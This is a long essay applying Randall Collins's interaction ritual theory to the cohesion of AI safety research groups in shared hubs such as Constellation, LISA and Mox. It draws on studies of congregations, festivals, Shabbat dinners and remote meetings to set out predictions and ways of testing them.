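# Interaction ritual theory and the in-person hubs of AI safety research

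## The question and the places where alignment researchers meet

In *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), the sociologist Randall Collins set out interaction ritual theory, his account of what holds groups together. When people meet face to face and share a focus and a mood, they come away with confidence and drive, which Collins calls emotional energy. The words, ideas and objects at the centre of the meeting become symbols of the group. AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and many of them work, train and eat together in a small number of shared offices, campuses and fellowships, especially in Berkeley, California, and in London. The theory may help explain why some groups of these researchers stay together for years while others drift apart.

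The people who fund and run these places believe that being together matters. In May 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a $3,000,000 grant for Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. Good Ventures' *Constellation*, the grant notice, says that people from roughly 20 organisations used the space, including some of Open Philanthropy's own staff. The founders of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) wrote that researchers who work alone are less productive and lack a community to "enhance their motivation and challenge each other's ideas". They stated this as a premise and gave no measurement. Manifund (2025), a charity that passes money on to AI safety projects, promised in its pitch for a San Francisco venue that a physical space would foster "deep collaboration". The fellowship programme MATS urges fellows on its *Summer 2025* page to come in person, calling day-to-day contact with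 the cohort a core part of the experience. Organisers don't all agree. Fieldbuilding Blog's *Against (most) community retreats* argues that conferences create connections more cheaply, though its writer has run many retreats and loves them.

Shared offices for alignment researchers have had mixed results. From August 2021 to March 2023, the non-profit Lightcone ran one in Berkeley that, by its own estimate, 500 to 600 people used. Ben Pace, who helped run it, saw little common spirit there and few new projects, except between people who already had a long history together. Pace made an exception for the teams working on shard theory, which tries to explain how training by reward forms values in people and AI systems. Constellation, another Berkeley office, was open by October 2022 and still operates in 2026. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford lasted nineteen years and closed in 2024,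 after the university's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising. Each of these groups shared a workspace, so sharing one cannot fully explain which groups lasted.

### Alignment, agendas and camps

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. It is the core of AI safety, which also includes security, policy and forecasting. The forum post *PSA* claims that most people in AI safety do not work on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. Its short list of those who do begins with the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a research bet by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. The number of people at a hub is therefore a poor guide to the size of any alignment group there.

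A research agenda is a set of linked problems, a method for working on them, and a reason to think that solving them would help. One agenda, interpretability, tries to understand the internal workings of neural networks. Another looks for mathematical descriptions of what a reasoning agent is. LISA's founders call AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the history of science for a field without an agreed framework, and they conclude that it needs many agendas, the most useful of which may not exist yet. They do not discuss how researchers choose between agendas, but while results cannot yet settle which is best, the choice may depend more on whom a researcher meets and trusts.

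An alignment camp is a set of researchers who share a research agenda, a vocabulary and a sense of belonging together. Its members can work for several employers, and rival camps can exist within one organisation. People in the field do sort one another into camps. In early 2023 Pace complained that they so often framed discussion as a "Paul/Eliezer dichotomy", after Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing started much of the field. Pace objected that far more money and staff were by then going to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had barely explained any position on alignment.

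A hub is a physical place where AI safety researchers from several organisations regularly work or meet. Co-location means working in the same building or city, whether or not people interact. Much of the available data covers only co-location. Lightcone, for instance, counted the keycards used at its office each week, which doesn't show who talked to whom.

Cohesion is how far a camp's members keep working together, use its terms and identify with it over time. It is different from the survival of a building or an institution. FAR and AI Impacts, two of the three organisations that had their main office with Lightcone, outlived that office. Mox, a newer hub in San Francisco, listed both as partners in 2026. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's farewell statement, its alumni are carrying on with the same questions in Oxford and elsewhere. Cohesion is also separate from the quality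 of the research, since a camp can hold together for years around a mistaken idea.

### The hubs and programmes

Most of the evidence on the field itself concerns seven places and two training programmes. Two movements that recur in their history, effective altruism and the rationalist community, supplied many of the early researchers and much of the money. Effective altruism tries to find the ways of doing good that achieve the most, and the rationalist community grew up around the web forum LessWrong.

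- The Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford, 2005 to 16 April 2024) was a university research centre. Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, credits it with the concept of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse. As a single institute it was not strictly a hub, but it is the oldest case of a group in this field with one home.
- The Lightcone Offices (Berkeley, August 2021 to 24 March 2023) offered desks and meals by invitation to people working on existential risk and related causes.
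- Constellation (Berkeley, open by October 2022) began as a project of the alignment laboratory Redwood Research, whose staff created it "to foster knowledge-sharing and collaboration". It is now an independent research center with its own fellowships and incubator.
- Lighthaven (Berkeley, since 2023) is Lightcone's seven-building campus for conferences and residential programmes. The reporter in Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes it as the default conference centre and clubhouse of the rationalist community.
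- FAR.Labs (Berkeley, open by January 2025) is the coworking space of the research non-profit FAR.AI, with daily catered meals and regular seminars.
- LISA (London, since September 2023) houses small research organisations, independent researchers and training programmes.
- Mox (San Francisco) opened on 15 February 2025, the date in Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF*. A year later it had 183 active members, 50 to 80 of them present on a typical day.
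- MATS (Berkeley and London, since late 2021) is a cohort fellowship, a programme that trains newcomers together for weeks or months under mentors. By its own count MATS has supported over 500 researchers, and its Winter 2027 cohort starts on 19 January 2027.
- ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in machine-learning engineering. ARENA scheduled its ninth round at LISA for October and November 2026.

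These nine hubs are not independent cases. LISA's founders named Constellation and FAR Labs as the kind of incubator the field needed, and Mox's founders took inspiration from Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR Labs. People also move from one hub to the next. ARENA graduates have gone on to MATS and to jobs at Apollo Research, a London organisation that MATS alumni founded. In LISA's early period, ARENA, the London extension of MATS and Apollo all had space there, so a newcomer could in principle take the course, win the fellowship and start the job without changing buildings. Collins would call such a path an interaction ritual chain, a series of encounters through which a person carries energy and symbols from one to the next. This movement also makes the effect of any single building very hard to measure.

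Geography is a further complication, because the hubs opened where researchers and employers had already gathered. LISA's founders chose London partly because it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI laboratories had offices, and partly because many capable people could not or would not move to California. Manifund wanted a venue in San Francisco because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there.

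### Four explanations for a link between place and cohesion

If camps whose members share a place do hold together better than scattered camps, at least four mechanisms could explain why.

- Ritual: meetings in person give people emotional energy and shared symbols, and people return to the group that supplies them.
- Lower search costs: a shared building cuts the time and effort of finding and judging a possible collaborator, so more joint work begins and joint work keeps people in touch.
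- Selection: hubs attract and admit people who already know and agree with one another, so that a cohesive group fills the building without the building having made it cohesive.
- Money: a hub brings desks, meals, stipends and access to funders, and a group lasts for as long as somebody pays for these.

Lunch at Constellation shows how hard the four mechanisms are to separate. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, says in a testimonial that every lunch there "sparks rich discussions about AI's future". Constellation employs an executive chef and credits the meals with turning the space into a gathering place. The lunches could be rituals in Collins's full sense. They are also an easy way to find out who is working on what, and only people Constellation has admitted can attend. Donors cover much of the centre's spending. If the regulars go on working together for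 a decade, we could not tell from the lunches alone which mechanism was responsible.

The organisers' own writing gives some support to each explanation that competes with ritual. LISA's founders list small problems that an ordinary office cannot solve, such as arranging a ten-minute chat with someone who will attack a new interpretability idea. This is essentially the search-cost argument. There is also evidence of selection at both LISA, which admits residents partly on "cultural fit", and the Lightcone Offices, where invitations went mainly to people in good standing with the effective altruist network. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, regretted having given in to social pressure to keep out interesting but awkward people. As for money, Mox was spending about $130,000 a month in early 2026 against revenue of about $100,000 and relied on donations for the difference.

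Search costs, selection and money can all explain why people stay near one another, but only the ritual explanation predicts that a meeting's mood will change how strongly people hold to an idea. Arnold Kling's *Sociological Man* quotes Collins's proposition that people "feel their way" toward the situations with the highest payoff in emotional energy. If that is right, an agenda can gain or lose followers because of how its meetings go, even if its arguments don't change.

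### What evidence exists

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of Collins's theory on AI safety groups. Searches for his name on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and in scholarly work found none. Writers close to the rationalist community do know the theory. Marginal Revolution's *The Randall Collins theory of ritual* (2013) shared a summary by the blogger Xavier Marquez. In Marquez's reading, ideology matters little, and a symbol moves people mainly because of its place in a chain of gatherings. Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, enthusiastically shared the same summary, and its readers asked why humans would have evolved to depend on ritual for motivation. Both discussions were about ritual in general.

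Scholars have studied the field's social life without using Collins's theory. The passage on sociology in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, along with a risk that the community's thinking becomes too uniform. Collins's theory would predict those traits, but selection of like-minded people could also produce them. Much of what the ethnographers observed took place online, where Collins's mechanism should be weaker.

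Any case for or against the theory therefore has to be inferred from research done for other purposes. Studies of online and in-person gatherings help show whether physical presence produces the feelings Collins describes, but they cover crowds and congregations more often than researchers. Experiments on scientists, and natural experiments in which a move or a room assignment put people together more or less by chance, protect best against selection effects. However, they mostly measure collaborations and papers, and seldom loyalty to a camp. Histories of earlier scientific groups follow cohesion over decades, but historians tend to pick groups that became famous.

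Sources closer to the hubs are richer but less impartial. Grant notices and organisers' posts record dates, sums and intentions, often as part of an appeal for funds. Lightcone's account of its own office deserves more weight than most, because the people who built the office were explaining why they had decided to close it. Programme surveys reach participants shortly after the event. ARENA reported that its 26 in-person participants in May and June 2026 rated their enjoyment 8.8 out of 10 on average, which measures enthusiasm at the end of the course but doesn't show whether they were still in touch a year later. Ethnography can document shared language and insularity. Comparing alignment camps that lasted with camps that faded comes closest to answering the question, but there are few camps, and their members differed in funding, leadership and research results as well as in how often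 they met.

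## How interaction ritual theory works and what it predicts

### From religious assemblies to everyday greetings

Interaction ritual theory grew out of an old question in sociology about what holds a group together when its members could go their separate ways. In 1912 the French sociologist Émile Durkheim looked for an answer in the religious life of Aboriginal Australians. By his account, people spent part of the year in small scattered bands, doing economic work that stirred little feeling. Then a clan would gather for days or even months. People shouted and moved in unison, each person's excitement fed the others', and they did things that none of them would have done alone. Durkheim called this shared excitement collective effervescence.

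This excitement passes, so Durkheim had to explain why the group survives after everybody goes home. He argued that people attach the feeling to whatever they were all looking at, such as the totem (the animal or plant that gives the clan its name). From then on the totem brings the feeling back, and members treat it as sacred. Soldiers treat a flag the same way, and will die to recover one even though its loss would not decide the war. Durkheim thought ideas could become sacred too, and that people can recognise a sacred idea because the group treats criticism of it as an offence. He wrote that anyone who flatly denied progress would have seemed sacrilegious to his contemporaries.

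Erving Goffman, a sociologist who wrote about face-to-face behaviour from the 1950s onwards, found rituals on a much smaller scale. People who ask "How are you?" in passing don't expect a full answer, yet a friend who walks by without a greeting causes offence. For Goffman, the sacred object of modern life is the individual person, whom others honour with small courtesies. He also distinguished people who are merely in sight of one another from people in a focused encounter, who together keep up one topic and one understanding of what is going on. In a shared office, two colleagues arguing are in a focused encounter, but the stranger two desks away is not.

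### Four ingredients

Collins took the mechanism from Durkheim and the scale from Goffman. In his model a funeral, a football crowd and two friends gossiping over coffee all work in the same way, and each needs four ingredients:

- Two or more people are physically together, close enough to affect one another whether or not they notice it.
- A boundary separates the participants from everybody else, so that people know who is taking part.
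- Everyone attends to the same object or activity, and each person is aware that the others are attending to it.
- The participants share a mood.

Ceremony is not on the list because set words and gestures help only if they get people to attend to the same thing. Collins calls a gathering that follows a recognised procedure a formal ritual, and one that develops without a script a natural ritual. Both can produce loyalty and symbols, but formal rituals draw a sharper line between members and non-members, while natural ones leave people with a looser sense of belonging. An opening ceremony for a fellowship would be a formal ritual, and a conversation that keeps six people at the lunch table until three o'clock would be a natural one.

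As people become more absorbed in the same thing and more aware of one another's absorption, they feel their shared mood more strongly, and the stronger mood holds their attention. Much of this happens through rhythmic entrainment, in which people fall into the same rhythm of speech, movement or feeling. Researchers who transcribe recorded conversations have found that in friendly talk, one speaker usually starts within a tenth of a second of the other's finishing. A gap of a second and a half feels like an embarrassing silence, and in angry arguments people talk over each other. Laughter shows this build-up most plainly, since one person's giggle sets off another's and the remarks that keep it going are often not funny.

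Collins also models the need for joint attention as a game. Two people each choose to give an encounter no time, a short time or a long time. If either gives none, both get 0. If both give a long time, both get 3. Otherwise, both get 1. The payoff depends only on whoever gives less time, so neither person benefits from the other's extra time.

The table in the book leaves out the effort of paying attention. Suppose we subtract 1 from each person's benefit for a long stretch of attention and 0.5 for a short one. With a fully attentive partner, full attention then nets 2 and brief attention nets 0.5. With a half-attentive partner, full attention nets nothing and brief attention nets 0.5. Everyone therefore does best by matching the others, and a meeting can stay stuck at half-attention because nobody gains by being the only one to close their laptop.

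### Four outcomes

When the ingredients build up far enough, participants come away with four things:

- solidarity, the feeling of being a member;
- emotional energy;
- collective symbols, which can be people or gestures as well as words and objects;
- a group morality, in which supporting the group and its symbols feels right and offending against them feels wrong.

Emotional energy stays with a person into later situations, unlike excitement, which ends with the meeting. The mood in the room does not have to be pleasant to have a lasting effect. Mourners grow sadder during a funeral and leave more attached to one another. Emotional energy ranges from enthusiasm, through an ordinary middle that nobody notices, down to depression and a wish to stay away. It also depends on the kind of setting. Collins gives the example of people who dominate an intellectual gathering but are shy at a drinking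 party.

The outcomes of one meeting become the ingredients of the next. People who felt solidarity want to meet again, those with emotional energy organise the next meeting, and the symbols give everyone something to focus on. This feedback links single rituals into an interaction ritual chain. Collins describes everyday life as a market in such encounters, in which people can drift toward the most energising ones without calculating. A researcher might move from one agenda's reading group to another's because the meetings are more energising, and sincerely believe that the arguments were the reason.

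### Rituals that fail, and symbols that fade

Many gatherings don't produce these effects. Collins compares two kinds of New Year's party. At one, guests spend the last hour before midnight blowing whistles and throwing streamers at strangers, and at midnight everybody embraces. At the other, they keep up intelligent conversation in twos and threes, greet midnight politely and say that they are tired. The guests at the second party are together in one place and separated from outsiders, but they never all focus on the same thing. The example is awkward for research hubs, because most of them hope to see small groups in intelligent conversation. The theory would predict that people there become loyal to their own small group but not very loyal to the hub as a whole.

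In an empty ritual, people go through the forms without feeling anything. In a forced ritual, they put energy in but have to work at appearing enthusiastic, and they leave drained even if others enjoyed themselves. Collins's example is academic job candidates, who after days of sociable visits suffer from what their colleagues call interaction fatigue. After enough forced rituals, people avoid that whole kind of event. By this reasoning, a hub can have too many socials, and a compulsory social may do harm.

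Symbols keep their emotional charge only while people continue to use them in meetings that go well, and without such meetings beliefs fade into memories. Collins gives the example of religious converts, who usually commit at a large, intense assembly. A considerable proportion stop taking part within a year, once they are back in smaller, quieter services, and many convert several times.

How quickly a symbol fades depends on where people use it. Fans and rally-goers share a symbol with thousands of strangers, and they renew its force only when the crowd reassembles. Names, reputations and stories about people everyone in a group knows come up in daily conversation, so they keep their force longer, even though no single conversation is as intense as a rally. This suggests that an annual conference alone would sustain an alignment camp's symbols only weakly, and that gossip and shop talk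 between conferences would do much to maintain them.

### Who gains and who loses

Rituals rank people in two ways. They raise insiders above outsiders, since a group whose meetings go well has more confident members and more impressive symbols than one whose meetings go badly. They also raise leaders above followers. The person at the centre of attention gains the most emotional energy, uses it to start the next gathering, and is again at the centre. People at the edge gain little and may feel excluded, which lowers their energy. Collins thinks the advantage comes mostly from position in the chain of rituals, and that most people would stand out if they had been in the same position.

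When one person gives orders and the rest must show respect, those who take the orders generally lose energy, and in private they often mock the symbols they have to honour in public. A weekly meeting in which a director hands out tasks would therefore tend to drain the staff, while one in which the same people argue as equals would tend to energise them.

Members of a small circle who meet only each other also tend to be attached to their symbols, take them literally and distrust outsiders. People who move among many different groups are less attached to any one group's symbols and trust strangers more. A hub that mixes twenty organisations could therefore weaken the alignment camps inside it, even as its residents grow fonder of the hub.

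### Thinking as a conversation with absent colleagues

Researchers do much of their work alone, so a theory of gatherings needs to explain what happens then. Collins builds on the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who held that thinking is internalized conversation. Small children talk to themselves aloud before this talk becomes silent thought. In one recorded case, a girl of two and a half, alone in the kitchen, dropped eggs on the floor one after another while telling herself "Mustn't dood it" in her mother's voice.

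Collins infers from this that successful encounters charge some ideas with more emotional energy than others, and that the charged ideas come to mind first and feel most worth pursuing. An intellectual ritual is a lecture, discussion or argument in which people focus on a concept, a problem or a technique of reasoning, which then becomes a symbol of membership in the circle that discusses it. A scholar who puts ideas together in private is also siding with some people against others and anticipating how they will react. Collins came to this view through a long study of philosophers, and he concluded that a great teacher gives pupils an intensity of attention and a sense of how to operate in the field more than a set of doctrines.

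Members of a circle do not need to agree. Lively disputes can provide much of the energy that makes the circle attractive, as long as everybody is arguing about the same thing. The evidence for this part of the theory is the weakest in the book. Collins can at least examine networks and published texts for intellectuals, but for ordinary private thought he relies on introspection and collected anecdotes, and he admits that parts of the argument resemble an essay.

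### A seminar and a floor of desks

The table rates two hypothetical groups from 0 to 3 on each of the four ingredients. One is twelve alignment researchers who meet for ninety minutes every week to argue over one proof, and the other is a hundred researchers who work at separate desks on one floor. The ratings are illustrative, because Collins gives no numerical scale.

| Ingredient | Seminar of twelve | Floor of a hundred desks |
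|---|---|---|
| Bodily presence | 3: everyone can see and hear everyone else | 2: many people, each in range of only a few |
| Barrier to outsiders | 2: the door is open, but a newcomer cannot follow the argument | 3: keycards and an admissions process |
| Common focus | 3: one proof on one whiteboard | 0: a hundred separate screens |
| Shared mood | 2: mild curiosity that can build | 1: a faint buzz from having others around |

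The seminar totals ten and the floor six, but adding the scores understates the difference. Focus and mood strengthen each other, so multiplying the scores fits the model better, and the products are 36 for the seminar and zero for the floor. The floor scores higher only on the barrier, and a keycard doesn't create a shared focus. If everyone works a forty-hour week, the floor provides 4,000 person-hours of co-location and the seminar provides 18 person-hours of ritual. The theory predicts that the seminar's 18 person-hours will do more for cohesion.

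Suppose in the fourth week somebody finds a gap in the proof. Two people try to close it and the others lean in. People interrupt each other more quickly, but the conversation keeps its rhythm, and a participant who has been quiet sees how to repair the gap. The group laughs and gives the repaired step a nickname. By the next day people are using the nickname at lunch, where it marks who was in the room. The person who found the repair speaks up sooner the following week. A year later, if a member calls that whole line of proof a dead end, others may be more irritated than the mathematical disagreement warrants.

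The same seminar can fail if the presenter reads out slides to people who are answering email, or if two specialists talk only to each other while ten others wait. The office floor still helps, because the hundred people who share it can easily meet in one room, and its kitchen may host a dozen natural rituals a day. But sharing a floor binds people together only through such encounters.

### Five predictions for research hubs

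Collins did not write the model with shared research offices in mind, so these predictions are inferences from his general claims.

1. Focused, recurring meetings matter more than floor space. Presence is one ingredient of four, and an unfocused crowd, such as the people in an airport lounge, leaves no lasting tie. Of two camps with similar desks, the one with an absorbing weekly meeting should hold together better.

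2. Commitment fades when the meetings stop. Emotional energy should go first, within days. Attachment to the camp's vocabulary and problems should follow more slowly, and most slowly among people who still talk shop with one another.

3. People at the centre gain most. Regular speakers, hosts and the person everyone turns to should leave with more confidence and stay longer than people who sit at the back of the same room. Handing the central role to somebody else should shift the gain.

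4. Members punish dissenting insiders more than outsiders. A stranger who rejects the group's symbols was never expected to honour them, whereas a member who does so threatens what the others share. The prediction covers the ideas that stand for the group. Where members prize hard argument itself, they may welcome an attack on any particular proof and still resent a colleague who rejects the whole approach.

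5. Online meetings give a weaker effect. Video and sound carry only part of what bodies communicate, and written messages lose the split-second rhythm. Collins expected large formal events to survive transmission better than small informal ones, because a big ceremony can rely on symbols that earlier gatherings have already charged. A streamed keynote should lose less than a dinner held over video.

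The other explanations for a link between place and cohesion lead to different expectations:

| If ritual explains cohesion | If search costs do | If selection does | If money does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings matter more than floor space | Floor space matters, because chance encounters reveal collaborators; a seminar helps until people know one another | Neither matters, given the same people | Neither matters while funding continues |
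| Commitment fades when meetings stop | Existing partnerships continue and fewer new ones begin | Like-minded people stay committed | Commitment lasts as long as the pay |
| People at the centre gain most | Newcomers gain most, since they know the fewest people | Central people were keener before they arrived | Whoever gets the grants gains most |
| Dissenting insiders fare worse than outside critics | Dissent matters only if it makes someone a poor collaborator | Few dissenters get in, and those who do drift away | Members punish whoever endangers the funding |
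| Online meetings bind people less | Online meetings work as well or better, since they reach more people | The medium makes no difference | Online groups last longer, because they cost less |

The most informative event for testing the theory is the end of a meeting series while salaries continue. When an office closes, people usually lose the meetings, the desks and some of the money together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Changing a seminar's format while the same people stay on the same pay would be a cleaner test. The treatment of dissenters is harder to interpret, because an insider's criticism is often better informed than an outsider's and harder to ignore, so a sharp reaction may mean that people take it seriously.

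Forums for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate are a difficult case for the prediction about online meetings. *Online incel forums generate "dark emotional energy" that reinforces toxic group identity* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of these forums, whose members keep a strong common identity through shared despair and resentment, without a physical place to meet. The prediction concerns relative strength, so one cohesive forum cannot refute it, but the case does show that cohesion does not strictly require bodily presence.

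### The charge of circularity

The weak point of the theory is emotional energy, because explanations that rely on it can become circular. An observer might credit a camp's success to its energising meetings, then cite the keen members and the success itself as evidence that the meetings were energising. If the theory is used this way, no camp could count against it. Collins replies that emotional energy is a variable that researchers can observe separately. Boyns and Luery (2015), in *Negative Emotional Energy*, still find the concept underdeveloped, and argue that this is partly why scholars cite the theory widely but have done little to develop it.

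Some studies make the problem worse by using "emotional energy" for the mood of a group during an encounter. *Emotional Ambience in Interaction Rituals* (2023) lists seven that do this, several of them about classrooms. In the theory, that mood is part of the cause, and emotional energy is its lasting effect on a person. A study that gives both the same name cannot test whether one produces the other. The article proposes calling the mood "emotional ambience" and having observers use gestures, tone of voice and the rhythm of speech to rate how pleasant, aroused and strong it is. End-of-course enjoyment ratings, such as ARENA's, come closer to measuring ambience than emotional energy.

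An independent test needs three measurements, taken at different times and from different evidence. The first is of the meeting itself. Observers who don't know what later happened to the camp could use a recording to time the gaps and overlaps between speakers and count moments of shared laughter. Collins also cites research that found speakers' voices converged at frequencies below 500 hertz in conversations they rated as more satisfying.

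The second measurement is of each person's energy, some days later and in a different setting. Observers could note who starts conversations, who sets their rhythm and who hesitates or looks away. Participants could record their own confidence in particular situations, which Collins considers more useful than asking how energetic they have felt in general. The third measurement is of cohesion, for example whether people still work together and use the camp's terms after a year. The theory gains support if well-attuned meetings predict later energy and that energy predicts who stays, and it loses support if either prediction fails.

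Such a study would also have to follow the same people through several meetings, since confident people make meetings livelier and a single comparison could not separate the meeting's effect from theirs. It would need to rule out two defenses in advance. Collins allows that solitary thought can work as a ritual, drawing on symbols from past encounters, so a researcher who flourishes alone for a year does not obviously contradict him. He also only guessed at how fast emotional energy fades, putting its half-life somewhere between a few hours and a few days, and he gave no comparable figure for loyalty to a set of ideas. A defender could always reply that a camp that has stopped meeting has not yet had time to fade, so anyone testing the prediction should fix the waiting period before looking at the result.

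## Studies of gatherings, online and in person

Several direct tests of interaction ritual theory have used churchgoers. Congregations suit these tests because they meet on a schedule, do much the same thing each time, and have members who can leave. Still, Draper (2014), in *Effervescence and Solidarity in Religious Organizations*, called such a test rare. Other researchers have asked festival campers, dinner guests and online gamers about their gatherings. None of these studies looked at scientists, so they are evidence about the theory's mechanism and not directly about research hubs. They help show whether shared excitement goes with loyalty, and whether people must be in the same room to feel it.

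### Congregations

Draper used the nationally representative 2001 United States Congregational Life Survey. Where services produced more collective effervescence, members also showed more solidarity, a relationship Draper describes as consistent and robust. Congregations with high attendance rates scored better on both. Longer services tended to be more emotionally rewarding, though extra length seemed to add less and less to members' attachment to the group's symbols. Crowded services were also more rewarding, but this depended heavily on members' social and economic status. Because the data come from a single survey, they can't show whether effervescence increases solidarity or whether members who are already devoted find services more moving.

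Corcoran (2015), in *Thinkers and feelers*, used the same survey to study giving. Corcoran predicted that people who feel positive emotions during services give a larger share of their income to the congregation. Corcoran also expected this effect to be stronger where most members share the feeling, rules are strict, members know one another well, and services are expressive. The data supported several of these predictions but not all. Giving costs money, so it is stronger evidence of loyalty than agreeing that one belongs.

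A rival account, the strict church model, explains generous congregations by selection rather than emotion. Strict rules put off people who would enjoy the services and contribute nothing, so those who remain give more. Of the studies Corcoran reviews, three found that strict churches receive more and one found no link. Draper also found stronger attachment to group symbols in congregations that forbid certain behaviour, but both accounts would predict that.

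In *God Is Like a Drug*, Wellman, Corcoran and Stockly-Meyerdirk (2014) argue that American megachurches, Protestant congregations that draw at least 2,000 people a week, are highly successful interaction rituals. Critics dismiss these churches as entertainment for anonymous crowds. The data cover twelve churches chosen to match the national profile. In 2008 another team gave a survey to every adult at every service over one weekend in each church, and an average of 58% responded. Excluding first-time visitors, there were 16,007 respondents. A further 282 people took part in focus groups.

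About 66% of those surveyed reported a strong sense of belonging, and about the same share took part in at least one small group during the week. In the focus groups, people compared the services to a drug or a high, and several said they felt miserable or empty after missing one. One man wished he could start every working day with an hour-long service because he fell back into his rut so easily. Others said the small groups kept them going between Sundays. These remarks fit Collins's claim that emotional energy fades within days and must be renewed.

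The survey also asked how much three features of the church had influenced people's decisions to join and to stay:

| Feature | Rated 4 or 5 out of 5 as a reason for joining | Rated 4 or 5 as a reason for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Senior pastor | 54% | 85% |
| Worship style | 58% | 81% |
| Music and arts | 42% | 63% |

A ritual reading of these results is that people come for many reasons and the services keep them coming. But the survey reached only people who were still attending. Anyone who disliked the pastor had probably left, which would raise the figures in the last column even if the services had never changed anyone's mind. All twelve churches were also megachurches, and without ordinary churches for comparison, it is unclear whether 66% is a high figure for belonging.

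Wellman and colleagues disagree with Collins about barriers. Collins lists a boundary against outsiders among the ingredients of a ritual, but megachurches work hard to remove theirs. Greeters meet newcomers in the car park, nobody has to dress up, and song lyrics appear on large screens so that no one needs to know the hymns. Wellman and colleagues argue that low barriers bring in more people, and that the larger crowd makes the experience stronger. This need not conflict with Draper's findings. Draper's barriers were rules about conduct, while the megachurches had dropped requirements about what a newcomer must already know. Newcomers often cannot follow research seminars, whereas people at nearly every megachurch praised sermons that a child could understand.

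### Crowds and dinner tables

In *Exploring the Sources of Collective Effervescence*, Liebst (2019) tried to separate how excitable people were from how exciting their surroundings were at a large music festival, which is hard to do with a survey of one congregation. The study combined questionnaires with records of where people were and how they moved, and used multilevel regression to estimate how much of the variation in answers lay between individuals and how much between places. Effervescence clustered strongly in space and was associated with being in a crowd.

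The festival was Roskilde in Denmark. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, eleven students questioned campers during the five warm-up days before the music programme, when tens of thousands of people camp, drink and party. They asked whether camping had been festive, noisy, hectic, boring or calm. Some of those words describe a crowd almost by definition, so part of the result may come from the wording. Campers who wanted a party may also have chosen to camp near one. The result concerns only excitement, which is the cause in Collins's theory, and doesn't show whether campers felt any loyalty a month later.

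Lunch at a research hub is more like a dinner party than a festival. In *Creating a space for the sacred in a secular world*, Gabriel, Koefler and Schneider (2024) surveyed almost 1,000 guests at Shabbat dinners, the Friday evening meal with which Jews begin the day of rest. The guests ate in private homes, with resources from a Jewish organisation that supports such dinners. Their answers pointed to collective effervescence there too, so it does not seem to require a crowd. Unlike office lunches, though, Shabbat dinners include blessings and follow a long tradition.

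Psychologists often approach Durkheim's idea by measuring perceived emotional synchrony, a person's sense of having felt the same thing as everyone else at the same moment. This is easy to measure and close to what Collins means by a shared mood, but it captures only a person's impression of what others felt. Two people can leave the same talk convinced that the whole room was gripped when half of it was bored, and only observing the room could show that they were wrong. *Why We Gather*, a study in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes the empirical status of Durkheim's account as an open question, although scholars refer to it widely.

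### Whether people need to be in the same room

In 2004 Collins said he had no systematic evidence on whether rituals work at a distance, so he offered a thought experiment. He imagined a group holding a ritual, such as a funeral, by conference call, with everyone able to hear everyone else. He guessed that all of them would find it unsatisfactory, because spoken messages are a small part of what makes people feel that they are taking part. Mourners would miss the uncomfortable postures and the tearful faces that make their own eyes water. He thought the call would work better if most of the group were together and only one person listened from afar.

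Collins also suggested that readers watch a match on television with the sound off, then listen to it without the picture. He expected the sound to draw them in more, mainly because of the crowd's noise. By the same reasoning, a televised funeral moves viewers mostly when the camera shows faces in the congregation. He thought that concerts on television or radio give listeners only a weak version of what the audience in the hall feels, even though a recording often sounds better. He gave no measurements for these claims. He also predicted that people would drop greetings and sign-offs from their emails, and that solidarity would fall as they did.

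In *Interaction Rituals and the New Electronic Media* (2011), a post on his blog Sociological Eye, Collins wrote that people asked him about electronic media more often than about anything else in the theory. When the pandemic later stopped most gatherings at once, he treated it as a natural experiment.

In *Social distancing as a critical test of the micro-sociology of solidarity* (2020), Collins calls mutual focus and shared emotion the key to a successful ritual. Physical presence matters mainly because it makes these easier to achieve, since people can see where others are looking, read their expressions and fall into their rhythm. Collins also revises his earlier list of ingredients, adding rhythmic entrainment to presence, focus and mood, and dropping the barrier to outsiders. He suggests that technology might produce quite strong rituals at a distance if it could carry enough of these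 signals.

Collins's evidence that current technology falls short is thin. He relies on his own observations, interviews and newspaper reports because, he argues, surveys miss small changes in behaviour and arrive too late. Some of the cases are still informative. When a snowstorm cancelled a board meeting of a professional association, the members held a two-day conference call instead. Collins, who sat on the board, later asked them whether they had liked it, and 18 of 20 had not. When somebody announced during the call that the association had won a large grant, nobody responded, since applause depends on people seeing one another begin to clap. The call comes close to the thought experiment of 2004, but two days on the telephone would tire anyone, and Collins, who took the poll, was also the author of the theory.

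Group size seemed to matter online. The head of a state judicial unit, whom Collins interviewed repeatedly between March and June 2020, reported good feedback about morale after online sessions of around ten people, but said it was hard to get a discussion going in larger ones. This is one manager's account of one organisation, and large audiences in lecture halls are also slow to ask questions. A film producer judged a video call half as valuable as an in-person meeting.

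Collins attributes the success of some remote events to feedback among the participants. In March 2013 the authorities kept fans out of a Tunisian football match because of political tensions. Supporters at home could tap an app that played recorded cheering through loudspeakers in the stadium, and the cheering grew louder as more of them tapped faster. Collins reports that enthusiasm was high. Each fan could hear the crowd respond, unlike in a broadcast with canned applause.

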